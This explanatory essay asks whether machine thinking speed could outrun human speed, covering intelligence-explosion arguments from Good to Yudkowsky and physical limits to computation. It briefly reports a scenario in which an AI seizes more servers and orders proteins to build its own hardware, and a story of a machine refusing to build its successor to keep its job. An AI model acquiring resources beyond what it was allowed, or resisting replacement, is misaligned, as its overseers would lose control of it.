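# Can machine minds run ever faster than human ones, and would AI developers stop at human level?

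## What the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that requires thought when people do it. According to a familiar argument, machines that match us will soon outpace us because computers keep getting faster, and nobody will stop at human level because the next step is worth too much to leave to someone else.

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, gave one of the best-known versions in a 2016 talk. According to *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), his conclusion rests on three assumptions: intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems, people will go on improving their machines, and human beings are not at or near the peak of intelligence. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris argues that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no cleverer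 than a team of university researchers should think about a million times faster than they do. He also argues that developers won't stop, because intelligence is valuable and we need it to cure diseases and understand economies. He says that progress is already under way and "there's no brake to pull".

The argument contains two claims. The first is that machine thought can keep speeding up until it runs far faster than ours, which is a question for physics, engineering and measurements of working systems. The second is that no developer would stop at the human level, because rivals would go on. That depends on money, rivalry and the conduct of companies and governments. Either claim could be true without the other. A law might keep everyone from building a mind a million times faster than ours, even if physics allowed it. Or a technical barrier might stop progress when every company wanted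 to continue.

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, treats the two claims separately in its case for superhuman AI. It argues that such AI is very likely feasible, since brains exist and nothing suggests that they are near the limit of what matter can do. It then argues that people will very likely build superhuman AI if they can, since the economic value would be at least on the scale of the world's labour market and the makers would capture much of it. The group calls the argument about incentives relatively uncertain because social or legal consequences could cancel out the reward, a possibility that Harris's talk does not allow for.

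People often use the same image for both claims, which helps to blur them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used a train in a 2015 talk, from which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published an extract: "The train doesn't stop at humanville station." He was making a technical point, because he thought it would take little extra work to get from a machine as clever as a dull person to one cleverer than Einstein. Harris had a different question in mind, which was whether developers would want to stop.

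### Three meanings of "no ceiling"

Few people who have worked on the question believe that machine intelligence has no limit at all, though some who say it has no ceiling may mean this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists limits that bind any machine, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information. AISafety.info, an introductory site whose writers expect AI to far surpass humans, also acknowledges that such an AI would not be infinitely intelligent.

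A more modest meaning is that no limit lies near the human level. Harris assumes this about the peak of intelligence. Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* argues that human ability is "not a natural plateau for intelligence" but a result of evolutionary accidents, such as slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Genewein and colleagues also think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, "at least" when one counts groups of AI systems working together, which leaves more doubt about any single system. Some individual tasks do have a limit that humans can reach. Nobody can improve on perfect tic-tac-toe, as AI Impacts points out, though a machine can still play it faster and more cheaply.

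Others mean that a limit exists but is too far off to matter soon. Whether that is true depends on the rate of growth as well as the distance to the limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a limit a million times above today's level would be only six years away. They also say that progress with current methods could reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade. A person can therefore be confident that human ability is no barrier without knowing when some other barrier will slow progress.

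### Why human level is a band

Human-level AI is a system that does about as well as a capable person at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Many writers call human-level AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they set different standards for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions. One, common in surveys of experts, requires a system to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as the standard, not the combined knowledge of all such people. AI Impacts instead compares AI with the human population as a whole, at the price of one person's labour per task, because no single person can do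 every job.

People differ in schooling, culture and tools, and they fail at large sums that are trivial for any computer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from this variety that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. That may be a fatal objection to a mathematical theory of intelligence. It is less serious for the present question, because machines can be compared with people without a single human level, just as giraffes can be called taller than people even though human heights vary.

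AI systems' abilities are as uneven as people's. Researchers call this a jagged frontier, which *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes as an uneven landscape of competence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes cases in which AI systems scored above the expert baseline on graduate-level science questions and on diagnosing difficult published medical cases. The medical result comes from a vendor's own preprint, and the doctors in it had no access to search. People did better at household chores, which robots do badly, and at a set of simulated office jobs, though the office test is from 2024 and its figures are dated.

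This unevenness complicates the idea of stopping at human level. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach human level overall will already be superhuman at many tasks. If developers waited for a system's weakest skill to reach human level, its other skills would already be past it. If they stopped when the strongest skill reached that level, they would have stopped decades ago, when pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed building limits into the machine by capping its memory and operations per second and deliberately giving it some human weaknesses, but they conceded that a machine held to human speed could still think better than any human.

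People also disagree about how long a developer would have to notice AI passing through the range of human ability. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the popular argument that AI must cross this range very quickly because all human brains are built nearly alike.

### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names three ways a machine could exceed a person, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any existing mind. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The collective kind is easy to picture in software, because a copy of an AI system can include its memory as well as its code.

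The speed-up factor is the number of hours of human-equivalent thinking that a machine does in one hour of clock time. At a factor of 100, the machine does a hundred weeks of thinking, or about two years' worth, in one calendar week.

| Speed-up factor | Thinking done in one calendar week |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 weeks |
| 100 | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 190 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 19,000 years |

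The bottom row is Harris's case, which he rounds to 20,000 years. The table counts years of round-the-clock work. Compared with a person who works forty hours a week, a machine at a factor of 100 does about eight working years in a week, and even a machine at a factor of 1 works about four times as many hours.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a brain simulated on fast hardware. Sped up by a factor of 10,000, it writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet over several hours. (A half-second fall would seem to last about 83 minutes, but the point still holds.) Only the thinking has sped up, so the mind would still have to wait for the cup, and anything else in the physical world, to move at its usual rate.

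Running more copies of a mind raises throughput, the total work done per unit of time, but not serial speed, which is how fast a chain of steps runs when each step needs the result of the one before. A hundred people can read a hundred novels in the time one person reads one, but they cannot read one novel a hundred times faster. If they split up the pages, none of them would have read the novel, since the ending makes sense only to someone who knows the beginning. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person thinking and acting ten times faster than normal finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would.

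The distinction applies to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model normally chooses each new token based on all the earlier ones, so it writes a single answer serially. The same hardware can write answers for many users at once, which raises throughput but doesn't make any one answer finish sooner.

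### Why chip speed is not thinking speed

The usual evidence for very large speed-up factors is a comparison between the speeds of brain and computer components. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote Bostrom's version, in which neurons operate at most about 200 times a second and a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. A writer in Nautilus arrives at the same ratio from different numbers, with at most a thousand basic operations a second in the brain and, by implication, ten billion in the computer. The ratio of rates is sound, but it does not show that machines think ten million times faster, because one brain step and one clock cycle do different amounts of work.

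Before it fires, a neuron combines signals from a thousand or more connections, and billions of neurons do this at the same time. A clock cycle is only the tick that keeps a chip's circuits in step. The online essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* counts the cycles that operations take on an A100, a chip Nvidia released in 2020 for AI work. Fetching a number from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 cycles. The smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles, and one large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model needs some 200 of these larger multiplications in sequence for each token, so it writes a token about every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second. Each token therefore takes roughly 28 million clock cycles. The figures are too old to show how fast models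 run now, but they show how little a chip does in a single cycle.

The essay concludes that current models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That goes too far, at least for writing. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 37 words a second, while a quick typist manages about one. Models therefore write tens of times faster than people, but because typing is slower than thinking, we can infer little from this about how their thinking speeds compare.

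Some authors try to correct the comparison between neurons and transistors by assuming that it takes many transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* is a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It supposes that each spike takes a thousand operations to match and finds that AIs could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. The page notes that the thousand is not a prediction, but the result depends entirely on that figure, and at ten million operations per spike the machine would have no lead.

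A sounder comparison starts from the total work a brain does each second, usually counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). Nobody knows that total precisely; a report from the funder Coefficient Giving drew on more than 30 experts and four methods to estimate it. The essay on clock speeds uses 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about what one H100, the A100's successor, can do. AISafety.info observes that running the same computation in a millionth of the time takes a million times the computing power per second. By these figures, Harris's machine would need about a million H100s for a single mind, and they would have to share one chain of thought without waiting for each other.

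The fast parts do show that serial speed could be higher than today's chips deliver. In the comments under the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips estimates that a machine with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the model could reach a speedup factor of about a million. For a model of 175 billion connections, it would need about 300,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The essay's author replies that in a brain-scale machine built that way, signals would have to travel so far that the speed of light alone would limit the clock to about 300,000 cycles a second.

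## The argument that faster machines would design faster machines, 1965–1996

Nobody has built a machine with a circuit for every connection, and human engineers might never think one worth building. But since the 1960s, several writers have argued that people would not have to do all the engineering. Designing computers takes thought, so a machine that can think could help design its successor, and a faster successor would finish the next design sooner. This supposed runaway, in which faster machines design still faster ones in ever less time, is called the speed explosion. The earliest version was hardly about speed, and the idea took about thirty years to reach its shortest form.

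### Good's better machines

Irving John Good, a British mathematician, had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion", he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

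Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, though he offered no calculation to support this. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, and replied that the machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

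Good's word "unquestionably" is doubtful, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the second machine adds half of the first machine's ability, the third adds a quarter, the fourth an eighth, and so on. Every machine would design a better one, but none would ever be twice as able as the first. Good therefore needed a further premise about the size of the improvements. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's name for this premise, the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design, but nobody has shown that this is true of machines.

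Good expected computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980 and to gain a speed advantage of perhaps a million over the brain, the same factor that Harris used half a century later. But because the brain does much of its work in parallel, he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too. He was not certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may spend many operations compensating, which a machine with reliable parts would not need to do. He did not equate a fast pulse rate with a fast mind, and he gave no rate for the intelligence explosion.

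### Solomonoff's growth equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a researcher on the theory of machine learning, listed milestones from a general theory of problem solving to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. He wrote two equations for the rate of progress toward the last milestone.

In the equations, c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when the community is still human. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Money buys capacity at the going price:

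dc/dt = Rx

And computing becomes cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers at work:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the human community on its own halves the cost of computing every four years. Once machines have doubled the community, the halving takes two years. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this back into the first gives:

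dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its own square, each doubling eventually takes about half as long as the one before, and the quantity becomes infinite on a definite date. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so doublings come at equal intervals and the quantity is finite on every date.

Solomonoff calculated that date for three levels of spending. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the entire human community has, and his equation reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending the wait is 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it is 21.51. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

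He took the middle case as his example. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost about $10 million, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. He assumed a rate of progress that would cut the price to $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" around 2036. In his equation, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, but only about one more year to reach a hundred times its original size.

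Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, warning that infinities in science usually show that the equations have broken down. He thought the weak part was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling forever. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new technologies coming to cut the cost by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had only faith based on the past. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for growth of at least a hundredfold.

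In his model, the runaway would happen even if every artificial researcher thought at human speed, because continued spending adds more of them. It is a runaway in throughput, in the terms used earlier. It depends on the assumption that a hundred researchers cut costs a hundred times as fast as one, although they may get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. Solomonoff suspected that this assumption was too cautious, since the parts of one large machine could share their ideas in full detail, while scientists have to rely on talking.

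### Vinge's shorter time scales and Yudkowsky's four lines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, put time at the centre of the argument. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid, and that it will include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". His evidence was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries out a solution by letting animals live or die. People can imagine the outcome instead, and so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would be another step of the same kind. The analogy gives a reason to expect faster progress, but no figure for how much faster. (Vinge also argued that competition would defeat any law against such machines.)

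Vinge also described how this process could fail. Some people at a 1992 workshop had suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If they were right, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected that hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design, leaving some very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. On this account, runaway improvement requires machines to become good at design before human designers run out of ways to improve them.

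The shortest version came in an argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out that smarter beings would not necessarily improve themselves faster. The task might get harder so quickly that each improvement took longer than the last. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered in four lines. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are computers, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers themselves experience them. It therefore becomes infinite four years after the researchers reach human equivalence, and the fourth line gives the mathematical name for such a point, a singularity. No gain in cleverness is necessary, he added, because "recursive Moore's Law" is enough. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every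 two years.)

Yudkowsky moved from "computer power" to the speed of thought without comment. That was natural in 1996, when new chips usually had more transistors and a faster clock. But extra computer power may increase only throughput, leaving each researcher thinking at the same speed.

### Why the doublings fit into four years

Suppose that the machines start at human speed and do all the design work. The first doubling takes two subjective years, which are also two calendar years. The researchers then move to the new machines and think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years pass in one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months, and the total is

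2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the time left before the four-year mark. After ten doublings, the machines run 1,024 times as fast as a person, and infinitely many more doublings have to happen in the remaining time, which is about a day and a half.

The same idea can be written as a differential equation. Let S be the speed-up factor. Speed grows at a rate k per subjective year, where k is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, because that rate doubles it in two years. One calendar year contains S subjective years, so the growth rate per calendar year is kS, and

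dS/dt = kS²

Starting from S = 1, the solution is S = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite when t = 1/k, or after about 2.9 years. The growth rate is proportional to the square of S. Solomonoff also derived a square, but from the number of researchers rather than their speed.

The equation gives 2.9 years and the series gives four because the researchers benefit from their own work sooner in the equation. In the series, they stay on the old machine until one twice as fast is ready. In the equation, they get each tiny improvement as soon as they make it, so the first doubling takes about 1.4 years instead of two, and every later doubling is shortened by the same proportion. Chips are released in generations, so the series is closer to practice.

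Both calculations start when machines can replace the whole research community, which may be long after the first machine reaches human level. A single artificial engineer among thousands of human ones would barely change the pace of research. Solomonoff allowed about ten years for building enough copies, but Yudkowsky's four-line calculation leaves that period out.

### If each doubling is harder than the last

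Hanson (1996) objected in a reply the next day that computer power does not equal smartness, and that somebody would have to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives some evidence for the first objection. Computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of the algorithms both grew exponentially. But the rating scale makes this progress look a little slower than it was. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of nearly two to one, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same amount. A straight line in ratings is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. In any case, William Kitchen (1996) answered on the list that the speed argument does not require machines to get smarter. It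 assumes machines that already match people and concerns only the effects of running them faster.

Kitchen thought the second objection was right. Computer designers already used simulators, design checkers and programs that laid out circuits, and there were many more designers than a few decades earlier. So the industry had never doubled computer power with a constant amount of thinking, and nobody could assume that two subjective years would be enough for each doubling. He expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time, which would then stay about constant, so progress would be fast but there would be no singularity.

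If each doubling instead needs r times as much subjective work as the one before, it takes r/2 times as many calendar years, because the machines are also twice as fast each time. If r is below 2, the times shrink and add up to 4/(2 − r) years, which is eight years at r = 1.5. At r = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra work, and speed doubles every two years for as long as the process lasts. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, which is the possibility Hanson had raised. The last row of the table keeps the work constant but adds a year for manufacture.

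| Assumption | First three doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | Date of infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (Yudkowsky's case) | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| r = 1.14 | 2, 1.14, 0.65 | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| r = 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| r = 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | never |
| r = 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13 | 67 years | never |
| r = 1, plus one year to build each generation | 3, 2, 1.5 | 14 years | never |

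Yudkowsky had claimed that under recursive Moore's law, computing speed would outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty grew. This is true of every task except making the next computer. A machine of unlimited speed could finish any finite amount of work, but such a machine can exist only if r stays below 2.

Chip research provides some evidence about r. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People often cite this as a reason to doubt runaway progress. The data run from 1971 to 2014, enough time for about 21.5 doublings at two years each. An 18-fold rise over that period is about 14% per doubling, so r is about 1.14. With that value, the series reaches infinite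 speed after 4.7 years instead of 4. If r had been 2, the industry would have needed about three million times as many researchers by 2014.

So the finding weakens the speed argument much less than it first appears to. But the figure of 1.14 is not very reliable, because a count of researchers is a poor measure of serial thinking. People in a large industry work in parallel, and some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time in meetings. If 18 times as many people did less than 18 times as much useful thinking for each doubling, r is nearer to 1. Kitchen's point about design tools suggests an error in the opposite direction. An engineer in 2014 had far better software than one in 1971, so the work behind each doubling may have grown by more than the number of engineers. Bloom and his co-authors also estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of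 skilled workers, which mixes the cost of thinking with the cost of laboratories and equipment.

Density is also a poor stand-in for speed. Eugene Leitl (1996) told the list that the two-year doubling was already over, that memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can fetch data) was hardly rising, and that the methods of printing circuits would soon reach their limits. He declared the end of the doubling too early, but he was right that the parts of a computer do not all improve at the same rate. Manufacturers can keep fitting more transistors on a chip after they have stopped making a single sequence of steps run much faster, and a value of r calculated from density would not reflect that slowdown.

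### If each generation takes a year to build

In Yudkowsky's four lines, a new computer exists as soon as somebody has designed it. Real chips have to go through a factory. If every generation needs one calendar year of manufacture on top of the design work, ten doublings take ten years of building and almost four of thinking, or about 14 altogether. By the tenth, the designers need less than a day and a half for their two subjective years of work, and then they wait a year for the chips. From there on, speed doubles about once a year, and no date arrives on which it becomes infinite. (The general rule that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the whole is Amdahl's law.)

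A month of manufacture would permit much faster growth than a year, but as long as the delay does not shrink towards zero, only a finite number of generations can fit into a finite time. Slow experiments have the same effect as slow factories. Loosemore (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, gives the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow to study how to make a chip. He replies that a sufficiently intelligent experimenter might find a smaller experiment that gives the answer sooner. That may be true in some cases, but he admits that nobody can know in advance which ones.

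A machine might also improve itself for a while without new chip factories. In the explosive scenario that Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of many more servers. Better software could make a mind run faster on the same chip, while more servers would mostly provide more copies. He expected these gains to run out, but by then the AI in his scenario would be clever enough to order custom proteins from laboratories by email, use them to build molecular factories, and make much faster processors. This would greatly shorten the manufacturing delay if it worked, but it depends on a technology that nobody has.

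The same paper illustrates how much a small delay can matter, although Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 further fissions, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of other products, and these kept the reaction this slow. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

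### Infinite speed and very high speed

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm, objected to the conclusion itself in a survey of technologists that *IEEE Spectrum* published in 2008. He argued that a computer that could design faster computers would not lead to infinitely fast ones, or even to any that people could never have built. He said there are limits to how big and how fast computers can be, so progress would speed up for a time and reach the same limits a bit sooner.

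He was right about infinity, because none of the calculations above contains a limit, so none can show that there isn't one. Solomonoff had said much the same about his own equations in 1985. But a process that stops can still go a long way first. Loosemore points out that Good was mainly concerned with how the explosion would begin and never tried to show that it would continue without end. Loosemore would count a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level as an explosion. At 1,000 times human speed, he writes, a machine scientist could go from high-school physics to inventing relativity in a day. He would still call it an explosion of sorts if the climb took a century, though that stretches the word considerably.

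Ten doublings increase speed about a thousandfold. If each generation takes a year to manufacture, they take 14 years, compared with 30 if the designers stay at human speed. Hawkins could fairly describe this as reaching the same place a bit sooner. Machines would also become a thousand times faster within one engineer's career, provided the limit is at least that far away.

The remaining argument for acceleration is conditional. If machines can do all the work of designing computers, if their designs make each chain of thought faster, and if the difficulty less than doubles each time, then progress should speed up until it reaches something that cannot be sped up. This does not prove that speed can rise without limit. Whether the limit is ten doublings away or has already been reached depends on the hardware, so it cannot be calculated from these equations.

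## What physics allows, and why clock rates stopped rising around 2005

No computer can run at unlimited speed, because the laws of physics limit how quickly a physical object can change, how little heat it can give off as it does so, and how quickly a signal can cross it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave the fundamental limits of the universe as one reason to doubt that AI would undergo runaway improvement. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, agreed that such limits "definitely exist" but replied that they may be too far away to matter, without saying how far. Rough calculations support him on energy, but less so on signal travel time. Chip makers ran into a much nearer obstacle in about 2005.

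### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found a minimum for the heat that a computer gives off when it discards information. Suppose that a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states of the cell have become one. But the laws of physics never merge two states of the whole world into one, so the lost distinction has to survive somewhere outside the memory. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat. The minimum for each bit is

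E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. In 2016 experimenters flipped a tiny magnetic bit with only 44% more energy than that.

Ordinary chips, nearly all of which use CMOS technology, are far from this limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that one 16-bit arithmetic operation uses about 1.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or about 50 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because one such operation erases many bits.

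Landauer's formula also applies only to very slow erasure. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, modelled a bit as a particle that sits on the left or the right of a barrier, and calculated the least work W needed to force it to the left within a time τ:

W ≥ kT [ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ)]

Here Var(x) measures how widely the particle's position varies and D how quickly it diffuses. The second term is the extra energy needed to erase a bit in a limited time, and it doubles whenever the time is halved. In the experiments reviewed, this extra energy was two to six times the optimum. A machine with a fixed power supply can therefore erase more bits in total with many slow parts than with a few fast ones, which increases throughput but reduces serial speed.

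### How fast matter can change

Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit that would apply even to a machine with unlimited power and perfect cooling. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist, proposed a version in 1962. He divided the total energy contained in a piece of matter, mc², by Planck's constant h (6.6 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds). The result, known as Bremermann's limit, is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram. Other physicists later objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle.

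A sounder limit comes from Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They proved that a system with an average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

t = h/4E

to reach a state that is completely distinguishable from its present one. Turning a 0 into a 1 is a change of this kind. Earlier theorems had used only the spread of a system's energy, which seemed to leave a loophole, because a system with a modest average energy can have an enormous spread. The new theorem closed it. A system that flips back and forth between two states can reach the limit, but one that passes through a long series of different states can manage only half that rate, or 2E/h. Each joule therefore buys at most about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> steps a second. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, later proved that a system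 attains the limit exactly only if the spread of its energy equals the average.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to a one-kilogram computer. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, assumed that all of its mass was available as energy, so that E = mc² = 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, and obtained

4E/h = 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second

which is four times Bremermann's figure. (Lloyd writes the formula as 2E/πħ, where ħ is h/2π.)

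Nobody could use such a machine. With all its matter converted to energy, it would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to radiate its errors away as heat, and to avoid overheating it could make no more than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would consume 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

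He also estimated how fast a kilogram of matter could compute if it stayed in its ordinary form. It contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the total would be 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. That is about 54 billion times less than the first figure, but still 10<sup>25</sup> times as many as an H100 performs. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because at a trillion bits a second, one pass through a memory of 10<sup>23</sup> bits would take thousands of years.

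Both of Lloyd's totals are for throughput. Dividing the same energy among fewer components makes each one faster but leaves the total unchanged. In the one-kilogram plasma, each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so most of the work would have to be parallel. Lloyd found that the computation would become entirely serial only if the kilogram were compressed into a black hole, which would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds.

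Even at these speeds, trial and error would not solve every problem. Lloyd also estimates that the whole universe has performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> operations so far. In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) calculates that a blind search using that many operations might still miss a pattern whose shortest description is longer than about 400 bits. Each extra bit doubles the length of the search, so a machine that ran a million times faster could find patterns with descriptions only 20 bits longer in the same time.

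### A mind that runs on one megawatt

Calculating a speed-up factor from Landauer's limit requires a power supply, an estimate of the brain's computation, and the number of bits erased per operation. One megawatt is a reasonable power supply. It would run about 1,400 H100s and cost about $900,000 a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

The brain's computing power is the hardest part to estimate. The Coefficient Giving estimate mentioned earlier comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He found anything from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible and put the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale (2026)* gives a range of 10<sup>15</sup>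 to 10<sup>17</sup> and attributes its width to differences in what is counted. Counting only the spikes that neurons send gives a low number. Adding the processing in the branches of each neuron before it fires, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the number by orders of magnitude.

For erasures, Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erases one bit, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 300 erasures per operation. The calculation is then:

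- One megawatt divided by 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules pays for 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> erasures a second.
- A mind at human speed needs 10<sup>15</sup> × 300, or 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>, erasures a second.
- The speed-up factor is therefore at most about 1.2 billion.

This assumes that somebody has written software as economical as the brain, and that 4-bit arithmetic is precise enough for it. It also assumes a machine at room temperature that erases every bit at Landauer's minimum, with no extra charge for speed and no energy spent on moving data or on cooling. And all of this work has to go into speeding up a single mind, whose steps never wait for one another. The answer changes a great deal with the two uncertain inputs:

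| Brain's operations per second | 30 erasures per operation | 300 erasures | 3,000 erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.2 trillion | 120 billion | 12 billion |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 12 billion | 1.2 billion | 120 million |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 120 million | 12 million | 1.2 million |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 12,000 | 1,200 | 120 |

Harris's factor of a million fits within the energy limit everywhere in the first three rows, though only just in the corner. The last row describes a wasteful copy of the brain and is hard to believe for a well-designed machine. According to *Does a label survive the loop? (2026)*, Landauer's limit allows a brain running on 20 watts to erase at most 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second, and every entry in that row requires more erasures than this for a single mind at human speed. A simpler check doesn't require counting operations. The brain uses 20 watts,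 so a machine that was only as efficient as a brain, and could put all its power into one mind, would run 50,000 times as fast on a megawatt.

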